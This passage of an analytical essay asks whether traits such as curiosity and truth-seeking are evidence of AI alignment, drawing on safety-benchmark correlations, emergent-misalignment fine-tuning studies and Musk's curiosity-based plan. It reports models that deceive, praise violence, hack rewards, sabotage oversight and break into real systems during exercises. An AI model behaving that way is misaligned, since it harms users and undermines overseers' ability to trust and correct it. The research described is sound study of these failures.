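A benchmark can have a low correlation with capability and still be invalid. Safety scores assigned by coin toss, for example, would have almost no correlation with capability and would be worthless. A property can also be important even if it correlates highly with capability. Moral knowledge is plausibly a requirement of alignment, because a model that can't recognise harm can't reliably avoid it. Ren and colleagues draw the narrower conclusion that safety researchers may do more good by working on problems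 that don't improve as models get bigger.

The correlation also answers a different question from the likelihood ratio. It shows whether a trait is commoner in strong models than in weak ones, while the ratio compares aligned models with equally capable misaligned ones. Either can be high when the other is not, as these invented figures show:

| Trait | Weak, aligned | Weak, misaligned | Strong, aligned | Strong, misaligned |
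|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds and reports flaws in its own work | 20% | 10% | 90% | 45% |
| Writes in long sentences | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Finding and reporting flaws is much more common in strong models, so it would correlate positively with capability. It is also twice as common in aligned models as in misaligned ones of the same strength, so it is evidence of alignment after accounting for capability. Writing in long sentences does not correlate with capability and is not evidence of alignment.

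A correlation of 82.2% still leaves some room for evidence of this kind. Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that is associated with the other. For ETHICS that share is about 68%, so capability leaves about a third unexplained. Some of that third is probably noise, and some may come from differences in how developers train their models. An examiner comparing equally capable models would see only this remainder.

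Safety training makes the correlations harder to interpret. A commenter on the companion post, shash42, points out that stronger models tend to be newer and may have had more safety work. That could produce a positive correlation even if ability did not improve safety. If developers later removed dangerous knowledge from their strongest models, WMDP's correlation would change even though the benchmark had not. Someone could also make a correlation look lower by choosing models with a lot of safety training.

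adamk agrees that the correlations are neither causal nor intrinsic to a benchmark, and says the method makes most sense within one class of models, or even one family. The main figures come from a mixed group, in which 8 of the 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5. I̶n̶ a sample of 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond 39% in either direction about one time in twenty. Models from the same family are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater, and the smaller figures for the bias benchmarks may mean very little.

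Another commenter, nostalgebraist, asks how the study accounts for the size of score differences, which rank correlation ignores. For example, MACHIAVELLI scores hardly changed from model to model, so the benchmark's −49.9% correlation describes the order of models that behaved much alike.

### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

The strongest models in the original study, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, are far less capable than the best models of late 2026. Two studies published in 2026 cover newer models.

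In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models, from Llama 2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash. They dropped eight benchmarks that couldn't rank the models reliably and grouped the rest by what their creators meant to measure. They then compared the rankings that each pair of benchmarks produced, rather than calculating a single capability score. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank models in a similar order, and each should agree less with a test of reasoning.

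Many safety benchmarks failed this test. Those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, a group that includes WMDP and the sycophancy test, the correlations with capability were strongly negative. This agrees with Ren and colleagues. The pattern appeared both in models released before October 2024 and in later ones, but the difference was small. Ignoring whether correlations were positive or negative, these safety benchmarks' correlations with capability benchmarks were on average only 0.04 stronger than their correlations with benchmarks for other safety concepts.

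The bias benchmark BBQ is a clearer case because its accuracy score agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15. Desai and colleagues add that companies often report only this bias score when they release a model.

Results agreed more closely between benchmarks that used the same scoring format than between benchmarks that measured the same concept, especially when an AI model did the scoring. This could undermine the distinction between knowledge and propensity. Knowledge tests are often multiple-choice, while tests of behaviour often need a judge, so some of the apparent difference between the two may come from format. Format can't explain all of it, because the sycophancy test is also multiple-choice and its correlation with capability is negative.

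Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, and Desai and colleagues counted every refusal as a wrong answer. Under this scoring, a capable model can look ignorant about weapons because it won't answer, a problem similar to the one shash42 raised about WMDP.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Its main group contained up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. It measured ability with MMLU and with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

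In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Two overall measures of success correlated with MMLU scores at 0.71 and 0.76, so models with more knowledge tended to be better at recognising unsafe behaviour. Models that scored higher on the two knowledge tests also tended to do better at ordinary customer-service tasks (correlation 0.60), but they behaved less safely in fictional scenarios that tested whether they avoided blackmail and leaks (−0.44).

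The correlation weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues added 19 models, bringing the total to 40. Among the new models alone, it was 0.07. These estimates are too uncertain to show that the relationship changed, or to support a general rule that more capable models behave worse.

An apparent trade-off between recognising harmless records and refusing harmful tasks also disappeared when more models were tested. The correlation was −0.64 with seven models and 0.02 with 18. A quarter of random seven-model groups drawn from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. Strong correlations found with only a handful of models should therefore disappear fairly often as more are tested.

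Wang and colleagues compared models from the same developer, which removes some of the differences in safety training. They covered six developers with at least four models each. The correlations between ability and safety varied in sign and were weak on average, at −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Models from different developers also differed in safety when their knowledge scores were similar. This suggests that something other than general knowledge affects how models behave, and differences in training are an obvious candidate. But the study had only a few models per developer, and its knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, may miss abilities that matter for agents.

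AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for knowledge, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with those on a separate jailbreak test. This result is more encouraging for people who want to measure propensities, because the two tests seem to measure the same tendency, and it isn't just knowledge. But that tendency is reluctance to help with harmful requests, which is narrower than alignment. AgentHarm also counts an agent that tries to do harm and fails as safe, so a slightly incompetent agent can appear more virtuous than it is.

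Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) also note, in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, that on several benchmarks agents have recognised that an action is unsafe and done it anyway.

The finding about knowledge has therefore held up well on newer models. For propensities, only the weaker claim that ability doesn't reliably predict good behaviour has held up. The strong negative correlations of 2024 seem to reflect the particular tests and models used more than a general rule about capable models.

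### Should anyone trust verbal arguments?

Ren and colleagues conclude more broadly that abstract arguments about alignment are a poor guide to what deep learning systems will do. For each of several areas of safety research, they list what they call "dubious intuitive arguments" for and against working on it.

Whether adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand deliberately misleading inputs, rises with general capability depends on the kind of attack. ANLI, an older benchmark of deliberately tricky language questions, has a correlation of 81.5% with capability, while resistance to human-written jailbreaks has a correlation of −31.4%. General arguments about robustness miss this difference. One argument is that a superintelligence wouldn't fall for simple tricks, so the problem will solve itself. Another is that attackers will improve along with defenders, so it won't. Both sound equally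 relevant to every kind of attack, so they don't help predict which benchmarks will rise with capability.

Ren and colleagues mention the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking that two things must be different because they have different names. Tests of "moral understanding" and "reading comprehension" may both mostly measure general ability, even though the first sounds like a virtue and the second like a skill. Readers can make the same mistake with the lists of AI virtues that developers publish.

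Ren and colleagues have a weaker case against verbal arguments in general. They list opposing arguments, so some were bound to be wrong, and they don't compare the correlations with predictions that theorists made beforehand. They accept that speculation can identify ways for AI to fail, and give corrigibility as an example of a useful idea that came from it. But they object to long chains of abstract reasoning that end in confident claims about deep learning.

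Instrumental convergence could easily become such a chain. The correlations fit the claim that capable agents would acquire knowledge whatever their goals, but this is weak support, because anyone would expect knowledgeable models to do better on a test of knowledge. The negative MACHIAVELLI result, in which the more capable models scored worse on power-seeking, isn't clearly stronger support. The scores barely differed, and the similar result for blackmail and leaks shrank when Wang and colleagues added more models. In any case, the theory is that power would help agents achieve most goals, not that every increase in a chatbot's ability will make it seek more power in a game.

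A correlation between a safety benchmark and general ability describes only the models in the sample. adamk and colleagues say that TruthfulQA seemed less closely related to scale among weaker models, and they think the same could happen with sycophancy. If future models flatter less as they become more capable, developers may have trained flattery out of them, or the models may have become better at recognising the test. The correlation would look the same in both cases. To tell which had happened, researchers would need to compare equally capable models that they have reason to believe differ in alignment.

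## What changes when a model is deliberately made misaligned

Researchers can make two equally capable models that differ in alignment by fine-tuning two copies of a finished model, which means training each a little further on a small set of examples. The first copy's examples are chosen to make it behave badly, and the second copy gets good examples of the same kind. Both copies start with the same knowledge and skills, and the extra training is short. A trait that changes only in the first copy probably depends on the model's aims. A misaligned model can have any trait that survives in both copies, so such a trait is weak evidence of alignment.

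Comparisons between different companies' models can't isolate aims in this way, because those models also differ in ability, age and safety training.

### Six thousand insecure programs

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a narrow fault introduced this way can spread widely. Their training set paired 6,000 requests for Python code with replies that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the replies didn't mention them. *Concept Influence* (2026) lists typical flaws: database queries that an attacker can rewrite by typing commands into a form, programs that pass a user's text straight to the operating system, and passwords written into the code.

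The training made OpenAI's GPT-4o behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), it also praised Nazis and lied when asked factual questions.

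Betley's team relied mainly on eight open-ended questions. One asks how to make a quick buck, another which historical figures the model would invite to a dinner party. A second AI model graded the answers. The team also trained models on several other sets, to find out what was doing the damage:

| Training data | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | Broad misalignment |
| Secure code | None |
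| Insecure code that the user requests for a security class | None in the original tests |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | The model accepts such requests, but lacks the wider misbehaviour |
| Insecure code only after a trigger phrase | Misalignment only after the trigger |
| Number lists with sinister associations, such as 666 | Some misalignment |

The security class is the most informative control because its code is just as insecure, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. An assistant that slips flaws into an unsuspecting user's code is a different kind of character from one that supplies them to a teacher.

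Even the corrupted models gave bad answers only some of the time. Mowshowitz, in *On Emergent Misalignment*, puts the rate at about 50% for a question about ruling the world, and notes that no question came near 100%. One harmless answer to that question is therefore modest evidence of alignment. If an aligned model always answers harmlessly and a corrupted one does so half the time, the likelihood ratio is 2. Five harmless answers in a row give a ratio of 32, provided that the examiner is dealing with this kind of corruption.

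Betley's team found the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe their own habits. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find each of a list of possible results. The researchers had not expected the real results from theory and rated them highly surprising.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, money, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money fast by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was about as susceptible, which counts against the idea that the bad examples merely reverse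 the safety training.

### Which behaviours moved

You can't tell from a single misalignment rate which traits changed. In 2026, Domingues and colleagues published EMERGE, a benchmark that scores eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. They fine-tuned each of eight open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) separately on 13 datasets, making 104 corrupted models. One dataset is the original insecure code. Six contain incorrect advice on cars, careers, education, finance, law and science. The other six contain bad medical answers, wrong mathematics, biased political opinions, made-up facts, sycophancy and malice.

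The benchmark has 3,202 test items, roughly 400 for each behaviour. For each model, Domingues and colleagues removed items on the subject it had trained on, since a model that learns bad medical advice and then gives more of it hasn't generalised. They also trained control models on good answers. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the control and corrupted models trained on the same questions.

Each behaviour's score is the share of the remaining room for deterioration that the training used up:

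shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model whose deception rate rises from 60% to 80% scores 0.5, because the rise covers half the remaining distance to 100%, while a model that goes from 0% to 20% scores 0.2. The last column below averages the unadjusted increases across the eight models.

| Behaviour | Shift after bad examples | Shift after good examples | Plain increase, in percentage points |
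|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 | 21 |
| Hallucination | 0.25 | 0.03 | 19 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 | 21 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.23 | 0.00 | 23 |
| Abusive content | 0.21 | 0.00 | 21 |
| Dangerous content | 0.18 | −0.02 | 16 |
| Sycophancy | 0.13 | 0.00 | 11 |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 0.04 | −0.02 | 5 |

In percentage points, anti-human sentiment rose slightly more than deception, which rose about as much as discrimination and abuse. Anti-human sentiment, which includes agreeing that AI should escape human oversight or acquire power, started at almost zero. Deception rose most by the benchmark's own measure, but the measure's formula magnifies changes from a high starting point. The unmodified models already deceived in 40% to 70% of the deception items, which pressure models to deny a fact.

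Helping with weapons changed least on both measures, followed by sycophancy. The increase in sycophancy came from models adopting a user's politics or wrong answers. They were hardly more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user asked whether they were sure. This fits the idea that sycophancy is a different fault from malice, since a malicious model has no particular reason to be agreeable.

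The AI judges were least reliable on deception and weapons, the behaviours at the two ends of the table. Domingues and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with a human's using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two judges scored 0.44 and 0.36 on deception and 0.30 each on weapons, against averages of about 0.6. These figures are rough, since each is based on only about 22 answers, but they are a reason to trust the exact order of the behaviours less than the finding that nearly all of them got worse.

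The average shift also varied widely between models, from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, to 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method leaves much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture unchanged. If so, its small shift isn't evidence that its character is harder to change.

### What the corrupted models could still do

The comparison works only if the corrupted models remain about as capable as before. Domingues and colleagues check this with three tests that need no judge: ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following precise instructions, such as rules about format). If a model's average score on the three falls by more than five percentage points while its behaviour worsens, they flag the result as possibly confounded, because a less able model can give worse answers without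 having worse aims.

Two of the eight models lost more than that on average. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points and also had the largest shift in behaviour, so some of that shift may be incompetence. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points, but its behaviour worsened only moderately. The other six stayed within 1.7 points of where they started. On average across the matched pairs, bad examples lowered capability by 1.4 points and good examples raised it by 0.1.

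Even these losses may overstate what the models forgot. Training on wrong mathematics cut GSM8K scores by 22.6 points. Domingues and colleagues leave this result out of their average because the test covers the subject of the training. After one pass through about 8,000 examples, the models had probably learned to give wrong answers rather than lost the ability to do arithmetic, but we can't tell which from a test score.

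Knowledge and mathematical reasoning therefore mostly survived training on bad examples, as we would expect from the convergence argument. So did instruction-following, which an examiner might easily mistake for deference. It changed by only about a tenth of a point on average over the 13 datasets.

The benchmark also measures coherence, which fell in every model, by up to 27 points. Coherence here means only that a reply makes sense. The benchmark does not test whether a model's preferences are consistent or whether the model is curious.

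Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, closely track general ability across ordinary models. But Betley's team found that accuracy fell to 47.4% in their corrupted models, and the TruthfulQA items in EMERGE also show a clear shift. So test scores can track capability from one model to the next and still change when a model's aims change but its capability stays roughly fixed.

### A character the model already knew

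Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o to find out why training a model on bad code would lead it to praise Nazis. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, each corresponding to a direction in the space of possible activity. Many features respond to something people can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

Wang and colleagues measured how active each of 2.1 million features was before and after the harmful training, then selected the 1,000 most promising features among those whose activity had increased. They steered the model with each one by adding the feature's direction to the model's activity as it wrote. Ten features affected misalignment especially strongly. The most powerful, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters in the model's original training text. Several others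 respond to sarcasm.

Steering the ordinary GPT-4o toward the toxic persona feature made it misaligned, and steering corrupted models away from the feature suppressed their misalignment. The increase in this feature alone separated the aligned models in the study from the misaligned ones without error. Some corrupted reasoning models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

These results suggest an explanation. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character from human writing, including villains. When training rewards bad code, the model can easily produce it by playing a character who would write bad code. That character has other habits, so the model acquires those too.

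*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering aligned models with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering corrupted models the other way brought them nearly back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

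Some evidence also suggests that learning the narrow task is hard to separate from becoming misaligned more broadly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuning changes a model's internal activity in similar ways on the training questions and on unrelated ones. They tried different learning schedules to keep the model better behaved elsewhere while it learned the narrow task equally well, but none worked well.

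Steering experiments are good evidence that these features can cause misalignment, but weaker evidence that a single feature controls all of it. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more false statements, while a sarcasm feature did lead to false statements. Domingues and colleagues consider the explanation unsettled because rival accounts rest on different models and data, and nobody has tested them against one another.

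### If the virtues come as a bundle

This makes it harder to dismiss a trait as a mere capability. The convergence argument is about what would help an agent reach its goals, but a trained model may have a trait because it came along with the rest of its character. If curiosity usually comes with kindness in trained models, curiosity is evidence of kindness, even though it would also be useful to an agent with bad goals.

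Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about advanced AI, saw this possibility at once. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he called the result possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far, because it suggested that "all good things are successfully getting tangled up with each other". He counted secure code among these good things. Writing secure code is a skill that would serve almost any goal, yet training a model to write insecure code made its behavior worse in general.

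EMERGE offers some further support. Domingues and colleagues measured how far the eight behaviours vary together across the 104 corrupted models, after removing average differences between datasets. One shared component accounts for 77.5% of the variation, and all eight behaviours rise with it. But the calculation does not remove differences between models. Fine-tuning strongly affected nearly every behaviour in Ministral-3-14B and none in Qwen3.8-27B, which would produce a large shared component even if the behaviours were otherwise unrelated.

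The traits that change together also seem to be mainly propensities. Corrupted models lied more and expressed more hostility, but they lost little knowledge or skill. Even the insecure code is a change in what the models tend to write, and there is no sign that they lost the ability to write secure code. So the fact that these traits change together is little reason to treat a high mathematics score as a sign of good character. It could be a reason to treat curiosity as one, if "curiosity" means a habit of asking questions and not just an ability to find answers. Testing that would require corrupting a model and measuring whether its curiosity changes.

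Whether bundled traits change together can also depend on context. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

When GPT-4o was trained on a mix of ordinary helpful conversations and up to 90% insecure code, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. But the model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when a prompt told it to format its reply as a piece of Python text. Training on the security-class data, which had seemed harmless, also made GPT-4.1 misaligned when the questions contained cues from that training.

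Wang and colleagues repaired a corrupted GPT-4o with 120 examples of secure code, after which almost none of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, so the good traits seem to return together, as the bad ones did. But Dubiński and colleagues gave corrupted models up to 10,000 helpful and harmless examples and could still bring the misalignment back with cues related to code. A repaired model may therefore have recovered its good character only in the situations that the repair covered. If an examiner never used the right cue, a hundred good answers from such a model would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.

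Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that the original result is mildly good news, but they argue that it matters little for superintelligence in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that the shared direction inside the model is real goodness. It may only be something that usually goes with goodness, such as respect for social consensus, in which case a far more capable system that pursued it as hard as it could would end up with something other than goodness. They give the example of an older Llama model that refused to explain how to gut a fish because this was not an "ethical activity", a refusal that resembles scruples but has no connection to the reasons for having them.

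Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish having a concept of goodness from being motivated by it. Today's models can adopt a virtuous or vicious character after light training. In their view, the important thing is whatever selects the character, and nobody knows how to make that pursue goodness reliably.

The distinction between the character and whatever selects it fits the evidence from Dubiński and colleagues, whose models switch character on a cue as trivial as a fishing trip. The claim about far more capable systems is harder to assess, because no experiment on today's models can test it directly. One reason to take it seriously is that Mowshowitz expects stronger models first to get better at picking up the general message in bad examples, and later to become precise enough to learn only the narrow lesson. Traits would then stop occurring together at the stage when an examiner most needs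 them to.

Bundling justifies counting a goal-neutral trait as evidence of alignment, but only in models trained similarly to those that have shown the bundle. Foot's claim about courage in humans had the same limitation.

### Misalignment that nobody planned

Models deliberately made misaligned misbehave in obvious ways. Mowshowitz points out that they aren't strategic. They deceive because that is what a villain does, without seriously trying to fool anyone. A model trying to pass a test would behave quite differently, so traits that expose the obvious cases may fail to expose that one. Experimenters also select for obviousness. For example, where a source offered both blatant and subtle versions of a dataset, Domingues and colleagues chose the most blatant.

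Accidental misalignment has looked different. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment but had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

A larger experiment at Anthropic comes closer to an ordinary training run. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 sets of tasks in which they knew it could cheat. In simulations, the model attacked outside computer systems and tampered with its own reward in order to score well. When there was no clear grader to satisfy, it appeared aligned. The researchers found no evidence that it was trying to preserve itself.

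In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises after being told that they were in a simulation. Nobody had deliberately made these models misaligned. The company found recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model explained away signs that the systems were real. The models kept working on the assigned exercise and never tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic's checks before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

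Weighing evidence fairly is useful for almost any goal, so the convergence argument would class it as a capability. Claude Mythos 5 failed to do this in the most serious incident. But when Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence without the preceding work, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model could weigh the evidence when it had no task to finish, which is all an ordinary reasoning test would have measured.

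## Curiosity and truth-seeking in Musk's plan for safe AI

Claude Mythos 5 explained away signs that it was attacking a real system. Elon Musk thinks safe AI depends on preventing this kind of self-deception. In his view, an AI that cares enough about the truth and is curious enough about the universe will want humanity to survive and prosper, even if nobody programs it with a moral code.

Musk had already made a version of this argument in April 2023, when he announced "TruthGPT", a rival to ChatGPT. He said that people respect chimpanzees and wouldn't exterminate them, and that an AI interested in the universe would spare humanity for a similar reason (The Decoder, 2023). When he launched xAI that July, he said he wanted its models to be "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking". He explained that humanity is "much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023).

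*Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes Musk's reasons for not programming morality directly into an AI. Musk worried that somebody would have to choose whose morality to use, and that an AI that had learned what "good" means might flip to the exact opposite. Alexander saw little evidence of such flips at the time, though fine-tuning experiments in 2025 have since made sudden changes of character seem more plausible. He pointed out that flips would be just as bad for Musk's plan, because a curious AI could turn into one that prefers boring moon dust to people.

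In July 2026, Musk was still saying that being truth-seeking and curious was the most important thing for AI safety (The Economist, *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, 2026).

### More interesting than rocks

Musk gave his fullest defence of the plan in February 2026, when Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison interviewed him for Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint. His argument has roughly three steps:

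1. An AI that wants to understand the universe has to be curious, avoid delusion and continue to exist. It will therefore want intelligence to last and spread.
2. Humanity is part of the universe, so the AI will want to know how humanity develops.
3. Eliminating humanity would gain the AI very little, perhaps a few more robots or solar cells much like the ones it already had. It would lose all the information in humanity and the chance to see what people do next.

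The third step is the strongest. It requires only that people be more informative than whatever the AI could make from the resources they use, not that they be the most interesting things in the universe. A curious agent also has a reason for caution that Musk doesn't mention. Extinction is permanent, so an agent that isn't sure what it will want to know in a thousand years should hesitate to cause it.

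Musk also doesn't assume that people will stay in control, which he thinks is unrealistic once AI is vastly more intelligent than they are. He says his conclusions are "only probabilities", and that trying to give an AI this mission is better than not trying.

### Good physics for bad governments

Musk's case for truth-seeking is that false beliefs don't produce working technology. If engineers make a mistake in a rocket's design, the rocket blows up. An AI that discovers new physics or invents useful machines must therefore be rigorous about the truth.

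This is right, but it makes truth-seeking poor evidence of alignment. An AI needs true beliefs about physics to launch a rocket, whether the rocket carries a telescope or a warhead.

Patel made this objection with a historical example. Physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union discovered new science, so they must have been very good at seeking the truth about physics, but most people wouldn't have wanted the committed Nazis and communists among them to gain more power. Musk replied that being stuck in a system doesn't mean believing in it. He cited the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who he said was put on death row for wanting to go to the moon instead of making weapons. Patel answered that von Braun helped the Nazis anyway, and called the physicist Werner Heisenberg an enthusiastic Nazi. Musk said people who can't escape a system will do physics within it.

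Both simplified the history. The Gestapo did arrest von Braun in 1944, but it released him after about two weeks. He was also an SS officer. Heisenberg worked on Germany's nuclear programme but never joined the Nazi party.

Even if Musk is right about what the physicists privately believed, his reply supports Patel's argument, because it describes people who understood physics, perhaps disliked their government, and built its weapons anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, remarks that such governments were content for their physicists to care whether rockets went up but not where they came down.

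Musk could give a better reply, since he told Patel that he wanted Grok to seek the truth about "everything". Nazi ideology included false claims about race, and someone who examined those claims as carefully as they would a rocket design would have rejected them. Truth-seeking can therefore undermine bad aims that depend on factual mistakes. But a misaligned AI's aims may not depend on any mistake. An AI that wants to fill the planet with solar panels can know everything about people and still want the panels more.

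Patel also pointed out that an AI could know exactly how an engine works and lie to people about it. Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier", since nobody can fool physics. But a physical test only shows whether the engine works, not whether the AI has told its owners the truth about it.

### What a piece of evidence is worth

The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under standard assumptions, evidence never lowers an agent's expected payoff if collecting it is free. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and that Janina Hosiasson had done so in a 1931 paper.

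Suppose there are two closed boxes, one of which contains a prize worth 10. An agent that has to guess has a 50% chance of being right, so its expected value is 5. If the agent can look inside first, it will always choose the right box and get 10, so looking is worth 5.

Weaker evidence helps too. Suppose a clue points to the correct box 80% of the time. The table shows the expected value of three plans:

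| Plan | If the clue points left | If the clue points right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose left | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Always choose right | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Follow the clue | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The general proof compares the same two ways of choosing. Write e for a possible result of looking, P(e) for its probability, and U(a given e) for the expected value of action a after that result:

without evidence: max over a of [sum over e of P(e) × U(a given e)]

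with free evidence: sum over e of P(e) × [max over a of U(a given e)]

An agent that sees the evidence before acting can choose the best action for each possible result, instead of a single action for all of them. It could still choose the same action whatever the result, so it can't expect to do worse than it would without the evidence.

The proof holds whatever the 10 units are. They could be ten lives that a doctor saves by choosing the right antidote or that a murderer takes by choosing the right poison, and the clue would be worth 3 units to each of them. Good's result therefore makes the convergence argument precise for one trait, gathering evidence before acting. If an examiner finds this trait in a capable AI, the likelihood ratio will be close to 1.

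Evidence doesn't always help, though:

- It may not change the decision. Suppose the agent is already 90% sure that the prize is on the left. If the same clue points right, the agent will still be 69% sure that the prize is on the left, and will choose left anyway. The clue is worth nothing.
- It may cost too much. An agent that pays 4 for a clue worth 3 has lost 1.
- Looking may change the outcome. If the boxes' owner sees the agent peeking and moves the prize, the proof no longer applies.
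- The agent may use the evidence badly. Good assumed that it revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then takes the best action, which Claude Mythos 5 did not do.

The result can also fail for agents whose beliefs are too vague to express as exact probabilities, as *Can free evidence be bad?* shows.

An agent that is curious only for the sake of another goal will lose interest once further answers wouldn't change what it does. It would study people closely if they could help it or get in its way, but would then have no more reason to study them. Its curiosity is therefore a weak basis for human survival.

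### HAL and the order to lie

Musk also warns against making an AI lie. He told Patel that an AI required to say things it doesn't believe, or to accept contradictory axioms, could "go insane and do terrible things". He made a similar remark to Nikhil Kamath in 2025 about forcing an AI to believe falsehoods, according to Newsio.

Musk's example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL was ordered to take the astronauts to a mysterious monolith and to keep them from knowing what it was, so it decided to kill them and deliver their bodies. Musk concludes that nobody should make an AI lie. Mowshowitz thinks the story is about an AI that does what people asked for instead of what they wanted. Mowshowitz's reading seems closer, because HAL found a way to satisfy both orders. It had no false beliefs about the astronauts, and clearer thinking would not have stopped it from killing them.

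The experiments on corrupted models give Musk's warning some support, because training GPT-4o on wrong advice made it behave badly in general. But the likely cause was the "toxic persona", not contradictions that damaged its reasoning. The wrong advice was also harmful, which makes it very different from the political tact Musk complains about.

### Scientists and fruit flies

Musk's plan needs an AI that values understanding for its own sake. Such an agent could still want to watch people after they stopped being useful to it, so Good's result doesn't settle whether the plan would work.

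Alexander likes the idea of a curious AI but thinks it would be a disaster as a complete alignment plan. He points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations, which would take fewer resources than keeping a whole civilisation going.

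The AI might also lose interest in humans. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, but once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of studying contented humans, an AI might find intelligent lizard-people more interesting.

These objections show that Musk's comparison of humanity with rocks is too easy a test, because a curious AI would compare humanity with everything else it could do with the same matter and energy. Patel asked why the AI wouldn't prefer whatever it could turn people into. Musk replied that extra copies of the same robot would add little, but Mowshowitz points out that an AI that wanted variety could make different robots.

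Mowshowitz also objects that Musk moves between two goals, understanding the universe and observing interesting things. For an AI whose only goal is to know where humanity will go, the easiest answer to predict is "nowhere". In Alexander's extreme version, an AI trying to know the position of every atom in the solar system could be certain it knew them all by emptying the solar system.

It is hard to say how much of this a real AI would do. Musk could reasonably answer that nobody means this by curiosity, and that a sensible AI would prefer a living civilisation to an empty solar system. But the safety would then come from the AI's judgment about what is worth knowing and which experiments are acceptable, and he would have to explain how it acquires that judgment.

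Musk seems to want AI to have more than curiosity. He told The Economist that people should try to make sure AI "cares about humanity" and wants people to be happy. When the interviewer reminded him of his old prediction that people would be an AI's pet Labradors at best, he said that Labradors are pretty happy creatures. Labradors are happy mostly because their owners are fond of them, and an owner who was only curious about them might treat them very differently.

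### Agents that play for surprise

Researchers have built simple agents whose only reward is a kind of curiosity. They developed the method for games and other tasks where an agent might take hundreds of actions before it gets any points. An agent that acts randomly may never get its first point, and then it has nothing to learn from.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded an agent for being surprised. At each step, a neural network predicts what the agent will see after its next action. The agent acts, and the program compares the prediction with the result:

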